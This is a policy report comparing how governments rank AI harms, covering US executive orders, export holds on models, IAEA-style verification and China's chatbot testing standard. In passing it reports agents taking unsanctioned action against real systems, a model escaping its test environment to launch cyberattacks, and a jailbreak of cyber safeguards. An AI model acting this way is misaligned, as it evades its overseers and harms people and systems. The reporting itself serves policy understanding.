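# How the United States, China, the European Union and the Global South Rank the Harms of AI

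## What does it mean for a government to rank AI harms, and why would an international agency need agreement?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can hurt people in many ways, and governments have too little money and staff to give every harm the same attention. A rule that reduces one harm also sometimes makes another worse. For example, a government that restricts exports of AI chips to slow a military rival may also make it harder for poorer countries to buy them. A government's harm ranking is the order in which it places AI harms when it must choose between them. In rough outline, the United States government puts national security and the technological race with China first. The Chinese government puts social stability and the security of party rule first, while the European Union (EU) prioritizes the rights of individuals. Many governments in the Global South, a loose label for the developing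 countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, worry most about lacking access to the technology.

These differences matter more because governments mostly can't deal with AI within their own borders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers in the United States and China build most of the most capable general-purpose models, but the risks are global. This is why people keep raising the idea of an "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) notes that policymakers, company leaders and technologists have discussed the idea thoroughly and often dismissed it as unworkable. Before tackling the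 technical obstacles, the members would have to agree on what the agency is there to prevent.

### Four families of harm

Catastrophic misuse and loss of control belong to one family of harms because both concern what frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) are able to do. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. It describes a short path to such harm, in which a model has the knowledge needed for a biological weapon, someone uses that knowledge to make and release a pathogen, and many people die. Nobody can simply delete this knowledge, because it is also useful in medical research. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their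 operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop. There have already been small-scale warnings of this. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

A second family of harms covers threats to social stability and regime security. Any government would dislike a chatbot that sets off a bank run by inventing a story that a provincial bank has failed. But if the chatbot gives an accurate and unflattering account of how the ruling party came to power, only a government that counts its own hold on power among the things to protect will treat that as a safety problem.

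Fundamental rights are rights protected in EU law, such as privacy, non-discrimination and human dignity. A recruitment system that marks down women's applications harms the applicants even if it never crashes and nobody attacks it. The harm falls on individuals, and a court can in principle remedy it.

Development and exclusion is the only family of harms that comes from not having AI. A country may lack computing power, skilled engineers, or models that work in its people's languages. The AI divide is the gap between countries that can build, adapt and govern AI and those that cannot. The usual remedy is capacity-building, which means help with computing power, skills, data and institutions. Schwab and colleagues study only how to reduce risk, but they concede that for many governments a fair share of the benefits is "the more pressing half of the question".

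No family of harms concerns only one government. Chin's comparison of official risk lists shows how much they can overlap. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes beyond rights, covering cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as harmful manipulation. We can see how a government ranks the harms on such a list only when two of them compete for priority.

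### Who or what is in danger?

Threat perception here means a government's judgement of what could harm the things it wants to protect, how badly and how soon. International relations scholars have used the term much more loosely. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Building from the Brain*, complains of "haphazard conceptualization" and distinguishes noticing a danger from noticing that someone has issued a threat. AI harms mostly call for the first meaning, because a government can see danger in software that nobody has aimed at it.

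The referent object is the thing said to be under threat, which might be the nation, the ruling party, the individual's rights or humanity as a whole. The term comes from the theory of securitisation that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) describe a process in which someone claims that a referent object faces an existential threat and calls for measures beyond ordinary politics, and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. The audience may accept it whether the danger is real or imaginary.

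In its strongest form, securitisation leads to exceptional measures. In 2024, for example, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the building of artificial general intelligence. A duty on developers to report large training runs is a more ordinary measure, similar to rules that drug makers and airlines already follow, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a government can impose it without declaring an emergency. They place a milder, risk-based securitisation between the two, which has no named enemy and leads to precautions and safety margins.

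The referent object matters because it raises the question that E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* puts as "Security for whom?" Governments could see different harms in the same chatbot, one with several hundred million users around the world. An American security official may ask whether it could help an amateur make a pathogen, and whether a Chinese laboratory could steal the model. A Chinese regulator may look at what it tells people about politics and how fast a false answer could spread. An EU official might worry about what the company does with the private information people type in, or whether the chatbot treats users differently by ethnic origin. A minister in a poorer country may notice that it handles the national language poorly, that subscriptions drain foreign currency and that no local firm could build a rival.

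All four officials could sincerely say that they want the chatbot to be safe. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares the vocabulary of American, European and Chinese policy texts and argues that governments use the same word for different concerns. Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety against accidents and security against enemies and disorder, so translation hides some of the difference.

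### Declared and revealed priorities

A government's declared priorities are the harms it says it fears, while its revealed priorities are the harms it acts on through binding rules, budgets and institutions. There are several kinds of evidence for both, and each kind leaves out something different.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and strategies | Which danger a government wants people to connect with AI, and whom it blames | Whether it would give anything up to reduce that danger |
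| Binding law | Which conduct officials can punish, and who has to comply | Whether anyone enforces the law, or what the government fears but has no power to regulate |
| Budgets | What a government will pay for at the expense of something else | The motive, since one data centre can serve defence, growth and prestige |
| Institutions | Which harm has permanent staff, and what powers they hold | Whether leaders listen to them |
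| Votes and signatures | What wording a government can accept in public | Its ranking, since states trade votes, follow allies and sign texts that cost them nothing |

Speeches are also a problem because many different people and bodies speak for a government. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five texts from American officials, experts and newspapers. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, militarisation accounted for 10.67% of the codes and regulation for 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. A reader who had only one of these documents would get the American ranking badly wrong. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to the speakers' mandates, and possibly also to the party in power.

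A government's actions can fall far short of its declarations. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. The rules covered risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

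Some of this may be hypocrisy, but these governments also face companies that they can neither license nor tax, as the same study observes, and a legislature has little reason to pass a law that it cannot make a foreign developer obey. A government's revealed priorities therefore reflect both what it fears and what it has the power to do. If it could easily act against a harm and does not, that is good evidence that it ranks the harm low. If it could not act anyway, the absence of a law is much weaker evidence, and its speeches deserve more weight.

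### Why an agency needs a harm definition

A harm definition describes a harm precisely enough for an inspector or regulator to decide whether a case falls under it. A politician can give a speech without one, but an agency needs one because it has to send people to particular places, accuse particular states and divide up the costs.

Nuclear safeguards show how much enforcement depends on clear definitions. The Statute of the IAEA names the materials it covers, including plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Where safeguards apply, inspectors may go to any place and see any data they need to account for these materials. This is a striking amount of access for a sovereign state to grant, and it is presumably easier to grant when the list is short. The Statute is equally clear that using the material to further a military purpose is a breach. Inspectors who find non-compliance report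 it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still fails to act, the Board can cut off assistance and demand the return of materials.

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material they must be able to detect. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which nobody can rule out the possibility of a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium, and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Inspectors plan their checks around how long it would take to turn the material into weapon components, an estimated seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel.

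These numbers depend on assumptions. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium, half the agency's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that if the agency adopted 4 kg, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. Members share the cost of safeguards on a scale that their General Conference sets, so changing the definition leads to a dispute about money. Both sides can still weigh the same piece of metal and agree on the result.

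If an international agency sent an inspector to a data centre to look for "unsafe AI", member states would want her to check different things. One might want her to test whether the models there can help with a bioweapon. Another might want her to check their output about its leaders, and a third might ask for a hiring system's records to see whether women got fewer interviews. A government whose main fear is exclusion would have nothing for her to inspect, and may object instead that the data centre is in another country.

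Even if governments agreed on one family of harms, they would still struggle to estimate its risks. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident because they can specify in advance the ways a reactor fails. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find that this condition does not hold for frontier AI, which has general abilities and works in open-ended settings. They study catastrophic misuse and parts of loss of control, so the problem affects the family of harms that most resembles the nuclear case. If a rule forbids models that give "meaningful" help to a bioweapon maker, someone still has to decide how much help counts as meaningful, and whether the maker is a novice or a trained virologist.

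The obvious alternative is to count hardware or computing power. Krawec compares a confidential inventory of the chips, servers and other hardware in a data centre to the itemised list of nuclear material that states file with the IAEA, though she thinks it would be hard to achieve because it requires a central body with the power to demand the inventory. An article in War on the Rocks considers a US–China agreement to declare in advance any training run above a set quantity of computing power. Inspectors could check both, but neither closely tracks harm. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described this as a general problem with red lines, the thresholds meant to trigger a drastic response, because defining them more precisely makes them match the underlying risk less closely. Counting plutonium has less of this problem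 because a bomb needs fissile material, and getting the few kilograms required is the hard part. Chips, by contrast, are used for both harmless and dangerous models. The relevance of a hardware count also depends on the type of harm. It can't show whether a model discriminates, and countries disadvantaged by the AI divide need more chips to remedy that harm.

### Agreement on words, on priorities and on a threshold

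Governments can agree about AI harms at three levels, and reports of a consensus often don't specify which. The weakest is agreement on words. According to Jackson and colleagues, 27 nations and the EU signed a ministerial statement on AI safety at the 2024 Seoul summit, and sixteen developers made their own commitments. The developers' commitments, the EU's AI Act and a Californian law on frontier models all call for developers to assess serious risks but largely leave open how. The legal categories also differ: the Californian law's duties apply to "catastrophic risk", a term that, according to work cited by Schwab and colleagues, has no direct counterpart in the EU regime.

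Agreement on the order of priorities goes further, since two governments that share it would make the same sacrifice when they cannot address every harm. They could still disagree about when to act. Both might rank AI-made bioweapons first, but one might step in as soon as a model passes a laboratory test while the other waits for a plot. In the twenty jurisdictions, prohibitions covered what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, and a ban on use cannot be enforced until someone misuses the system.

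A threshold for action is a measured point at which somebody must do something. An agency needs its members to agree on such a threshold for at least one harm, but they can do so without ranking harms the same way. The IAEA's Statute combines inspection with help for peaceful nuclear power, including for poorer regions, so a state could join for the reactors and accept the inspectors. Members also don't need to share a referent object, meaning the thing they want to protect. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe a state that fears AI-designed pathogens only as a threat to itself and makes its developers build in safeguards. Those safeguards also make its neighbours safer, whatever the neighbours were worried about.

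The ranking also matters when governments decide what they will give up. Inspections expose secrets, and the *War on the Rocks* article warns that every added measure of assurance may reveal something of strategic value. A government that most fears a rival's lead in AI could accept the exact definition of a bioweapon risk and still refuse to admit foreign inspectors to the laboratories they would need to check.

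## Which AI harms does the United States government put first?

The Trump administration treats losing the AI race to China as the worst outcome, with AI-enabled cyberattacks on American systems a close second. It gives some attention to biological and chemical weapons, mostly through voluntary tests. Discrimination and disinformation, which the Biden administration listed among the dangers of AI, have largely disappeared from the main federal documents. The administration now treats loss of control mainly as a question of whether the armed forces can rely on their own equipment.

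Four documents show how this ranking developed. The White House issued the two most recent three days apart in June 2026. They are *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, and *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

| Document | Main harms in it | Whom it binds |
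|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, discrimination, fraud, disinformation, lost jobs | Developers of the largest models, who had to report to the government |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Losing the race, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, ideological bias in models | Nobody outside government, since it is a list of recommendations to agencies |
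| Executive Order 14409 (2 June 2026) | Cyberattacks, theft of American technology | Federal agencies; developers can choose whether to take part |
| NSPM-11 (5 June 2026) | Adversaries' military AI, slow adoption, suppliers who can switch systems off, unlawful surveillance | Military and intelligence agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers |

### From a long list of harms to a race

President Biden's order listed the most harms and imposed the only real duty on developers. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government how it was training the model, how it was protecting the model from theft, and how the model had performed in safety tests. The order defined a dangerous model as one that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Some technology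 groups discussed challenging these rules, according to the news outlet NOTUS, but Trump revoked the whole order the day he returned to office.

The revocation ended the parts about discrimination and jobs, which Trump's supporters disliked most. It also ended the reporting duty, even though that duty was aimed at weapons and cyberattacks, which the new administration said it took seriously.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, still addressed catastrophic misuse. It called on federal evaluators to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, and on federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The plan gave less priority to harms to individuals, and recommended deleting references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's standard guide to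 AI risk. It also raised a different concern about speech, that models might have a political slant built in.

In the plan, the administration complained that international efforts had produced burdensome regulations and "vague 'codes of conduct'", or had come under the influence of Chinese companies, as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*. An executive order from the same month, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, aimed to reduce the world's dependence on AI from America's adversaries. In this version of the race, the United States could have the best models and still lose if other countries built their economies on Chinese ones.

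### Two threats at once

These documents express fears about both what AI models can do and who has the best ones. Some measures address both fears, such as better laboratory security, which keeps models away from criminals and the Chinese government. But three months of government testing before a release gives a Chinese competitor three months to catch up, so an administration that cares about both has to decide how much delay it will accept.

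The Trump administration faced this choice in spring 2026, after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos turned out to be very good at finding security flaws in software. Binkley and O'Brien (2026) report in *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting in April to warn them about the model. Officials then drafted an order on vetting the most powerful models. On 21 May Trump called off the signing ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

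Trump signed a weaker version of the order twelve days later. The earlier draft had asked developers to give the government access to their models 90 days before release, while the final order asked for 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump's worry about China may not have been the only cause. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off* (2026) credits industry lobbying, and adds that much of Trump's movement favours regulation. Still, the government gave up two-thirds of the time it would have had to look for dangerous capabilities, and the reason Trump gave in public was the race with China.

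### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order sets up a procedure for the most capable models:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The order gave them 60 days.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
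3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that the operators of critical infrastructure get a chance to use the model for defence before it spreads further.

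Developers can decline to take part. The thirty-day period is a maximum, and it ends when the first outside partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order has no procedure for what happens if officials find something alarming. Under its terms, the section cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer that ignored the government's concerns would not violate the order.

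The firm duties fall on federal agencies, which must strengthen the defences of government computers within 30 days. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. This is an unusual job for a finance ministry, but it makes sense after the bankers' meeting in April. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

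Biological weapons, loss of control and fundamental rights don't appear in the order. The absence of biological weapons is weak evidence that the administration doesn't care about them, because the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests for them. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the center has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, covering biosecurity, chemical weapons and cybersecurity. But only cyber risk received its own order, with deadlines and a role for the NSA.

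The NSA's threshold could serve as a definition of harm, since an official can use it to decide whether a given model is covered. But it is classified, so no foreign government can adopt it or check how the NSA applies it. The voluntary framework, which the White House finalised in August 2026, was also still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted it made public. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) points out that the big companies had read it but most open-source developers had not.

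### The armed forces and their suppliers

NSPM-11 covers the government's own use of AI, and the main danger it describes is that the United States will adopt too little AI. In the memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for slowing adoption while competitors built autonomous military systems with little regard for human oversight. He orders agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay" and replaces the Biden-era memorandum NSM-25. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

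The memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and officials must be able to monitor and correct what a system does. Researchers who worry about AI escaping human control want much the same properties. Under the memorandum, however, military commanders must stay in control, and a software company can threaten that control as much as a malfunction can. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade a system the forces depend on, or change it significantly without approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, although agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year.

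This is probably due in part to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of its models. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic insisted on keeping its restrictions against autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and a federal court later issued an injunction against the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic saw the restrictions as protection against harm, but to the Pentagon they meant that a supplier might refuse to cooperate at a bad moment.

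One paragraph of the memorandum covers individual rights, barring agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls this lip service. The wording leaves agencies free to carry out any surveillance that existing law allows, which was the point in dispute with Anthropic.

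The memorandum also tells the intelligence agencies to prioritise information on foreign AI technology and on foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. The administration could plausibly treat a European law meant to prevent AI harms as such a threat, for example, if the law led American companies to lose customers.

### The hold on Anthropic's models

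A week later, on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that neither document had led the industry to expect. It barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone in response.

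The government's letter didn't describe the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. The company replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that new releases would practically stop if the government applied this standard to everyone.

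Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order which said that its provisions could not be used to create a licensing requirement. The hold didn't breach that order, because officials relied on a different legal authority. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies this as most likely the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company it needs a licence. Officials often use this power to stop sales of chip technology to China, but they had never used it so broadly, or on AI models that hundreds of millions of people could already use.

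The restrictions lasted eighteen days. The government first let more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the decision partly by saying that it would "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

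The Commerce Department took one of the country's most capable models off the market worldwide because of a cyber risk, at a real cost to an American company that considered the risk trivial. This hold would be hard to explain if the administration always put the AI race first, and it is much stronger evidence than a speech that the administration fears such risks.

It is less clear what the officials feared. Under the directive, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 and foreigners could not, whatever their purpose. This fits a fear of foreign adversaries better than a fear of misuse in general. But the officials may also have drawn the line there because export controls work by separating Americans from foreigners, and the government had no licensing law for AI models to use instead.

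Another possible explanation, which Just Security mentions as speculation, is that the administration was singling out Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute. The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against this. Axios reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers, and the company did so, although this was a request, whereas Anthropic received an order.

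Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that in July the administration went on to decide which companies could use the newest models (CNBC's report appears in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The most plausible interpretation is that alarm about a particular cyber capability can take priority over the AI race for a few weeks, but that the administration doesn't want a permanent rule that would let this happen regularly.

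### "Speculative risks" and "real-world harms"

Before Mythos, officials were much more dismissive of AI safety. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. He told the governments gathered in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He praised Vice President J.D. Vance's speech in Paris a year earlier for turning the conversation from safety to opportunity, but complained that many international forums still had an atmosphere of fear.

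Kratsios argued against focusing on "safety and speculative risks". He said heavy rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, and keep developing countries from taking full part in the AI economy. He also warned that a central authority set up in the name of safety could use AI for "tyrannical control", and said each country should govern AI for itself because people in different countries have different needs. He pointed to nuclear power as a technology that fear had held back for decades. People who want an "IAEA for AI" draw nearly the opposite lesson, since international inspection helped make civilian nuclear power acceptable.

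The economic argument has some force, because compliance costs money and burdens small developers more. But the administration's system has a similar effect without any regulation if large companies can read the testing framework and most open-source developers can't. The argument for local governance works best for harms that stay local, such as those chatbots pose to schoolchildren. It is weaker for harms that cross borders, because a country can't by itself protect its banks from a hacker who uses a model built elsewhere.

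The harms Kratsios took seriously were ones that national law or American exports could address. He wanted Congress to protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property and safeguard workers. He also acknowledged that developing countries were falling behind, and offered them loans, technical volunteers and help in buying American AI.

The speech depends heavily on the word "speculative". Two months after Kratsios used it, the Treasury secretary warned bankers about an AI model. Defenders of the administration could say that the government should wait for evidence and then act fast. But when it did act against Fable 5, it had no public procedure to follow and used a letter that it never published.

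By June the administration's vocabulary had changed. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg also leads Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. At an Atlantic Council event the day before Trump signed Executive Order 14409, he said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But Nextgov/FCW reports that he also spoke of possible benefits from coordinating with other countries on "real-world harms", such as cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration hadn't yet decided how to coordinate.

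Helberg's examples are all harms that have already happened, and they don't include biological weapons or loss of control. He was speaking off the cuff and may not have meant the list to be complete, but the following day's order also put cyber risk first and mentioned neither of the other two. His remarks are compatible with agreements between governments on specific threats, but they give little reason to hope that Washington will join an agency with powers of its own.

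### The quarrel at home

Many American officials would rank the harms differently. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish their plans for managing these risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

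So a state government put loss of control into binding law while the federal government was leaving it to voluntary tests and military contracts. The Trump administration responded by opposing state AI laws in general. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He argued that American companies couldn't win the AI race while following fifty different sets of rules.

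Congress could settle the matter with a federal law but hasn't. In August 2026 Senate Democrats criticized the administration's approach as "unpredictable", according to the headline of Gioino's *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (2026). The same week, Trump pushed back against lawmakers who wanted new controls because the controls risked burdening a fast-growing industry (PYMNTS, *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls*, 2026). In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) found Congress still divided and inactive in mid-September.

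In July, a new OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and conducted more than 17,000 cyberattacks, a real but limited case of loss of control. When Mitchell (2026) asked Trump about it in *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*, the president gave perhaps his clearest statement on the trade-off between controlling AI and competing with China. He said his administration was looking at controls and had to be "careful in both ways", but did not want to restrict companies so much that "all of a sudden we come in second to China". He also said China had virtually no controls, which is wrong because Beijing has binding rules on chatbots.

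In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that his company and its rivals had to slow down AI development. He promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's internal work and asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would match the commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI also agreed. Two days later Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". He allowed that guardrails were possible but said "negative forces" were raising dangers that would never come about. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, notes that the companies whose call he rejected build most of the models the United States relies on in its race with China. The following Monday Trump claimed that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump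 dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI, gave a fuller reply. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports his view that the companies were free to slow down by themselves and should stop asking for something in return. He thought product liability should deal with any damage their products did, and that the government did not need to approve models in advance. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works poorly for the largest harms, because a court can award damages only after the event and no company could pay for a catastrophe. It also doesn't solve the coordination problem Amodei raised. A company that slows down alone may lose business to competitors that don't, and antitrust law limits what it can agree with them.

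The dispute depends partly on how large the American lead is and how much of it the country can safely lose. Trump said in July that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If that is true, a few months of extra testing shouldn't erase the lead, and his case against delay is weaker. His case would be stronger if the lead were narrow or if Chinese laboratories could easily copy American models, a danger that NSPM-11 also addresses.

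The administration has since moved somewhat closer to the companies' position without accepting binding rules. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord, which Vance presented as proof that the government preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. On 3 December the chairs of Trump's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. This is close to what Amodei offered in September, but the accord is nonbinding, so a company that misses the deadline breaks no law.

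## Which AI harms does China's government put first?

China's binding rules for AI companies put political and social stability first. Before a company offers a chatbot to the public, it has to test whether the chatbot will incite people against the state. The same test covers discrimination, privacy and copyright, but not biological weapons or loss of control over AI. Officials have written about those extreme risks since 2024, at greater length every year, but almost entirely in guidance that companies don't have to follow. When Chinese diplomats address other governments, they talk mostly about the risk that a few rich countries could keep everyone else from developing AI.

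### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and a translator's choice between them can be arbitrary. The official English title of China's national standard for testing chatbots begins "Basic security requirements". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the same text as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). CSET chose "safety" because the text mainly covers accidents and unforeseen problems, rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. But the committee behind the standard used "safety" in the English title of its other main text on AI, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Readers who see only the official English titles might think the two texts are about different things.

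The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", but neither translation suggests the meaning that matters most to Chinese regulators. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a discussion among four analysts about the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Paul Triolo observes that *anquan* has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to loss of control, cyber operations or weapons. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from contacts close to the regulators that, in practice, regulators take it to mean security and control of information.

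This could cause trouble in an agreement between governments. If they promise in English to cooperate on "AI safety", the Chinese version will use the word *anquan*, and a Chinese official could in good faith count removing political criticism as keeping the promise. Conversely, a Western reader who knows how Chinese censors use the word may dismiss a Chinese text as being about censorship when it is about AI models that resist being switched off.

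### What a company must test before release

China's main binding rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other central bodies in July 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Article 4 requires providers to uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, deal fairly with competitors and customers, respect individual rights, and be adequately transparent and reliable. Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion or social mobilization capabilities" to register with regulators and pass a security assessment before release, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026).

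China singles out AI services that can influence what many people think or bring them together to act, whereas American officials have identified dangerous models by the computing power used to train them or by their hacking capability. The Chinese criterion therefore covers a weak model in a popular app, but not a much more powerful one that a laboratory uses only for its own research.

Rules from 2022 already required companies to file their recommendation algorithms with the regulator, and the Interim Measures extended that duty to generative AI. Filing a model is more demanding because the company must also submit a safety assessment. The standard builds on a 2024 technical document of the same title, which includes this procedure. The standard's drafters included staff from Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

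The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Companies must write more test questions for some groups than for others:

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, undermining social stability, spreading false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
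| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to physical or mental health |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers about medicine or finance |

A company needs at least 2,000 questions in total, covering every language the service supports, and must update them monthly. The model passes if at least 90% of the sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks.

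Political content also matters before and after this test. Companies must sample each source of training data and reject any source with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content. They must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for detecting forbidden content and update it weekly. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. After launch, companies must monitor what users type and announce that repeated illegal input can lead to suspension.

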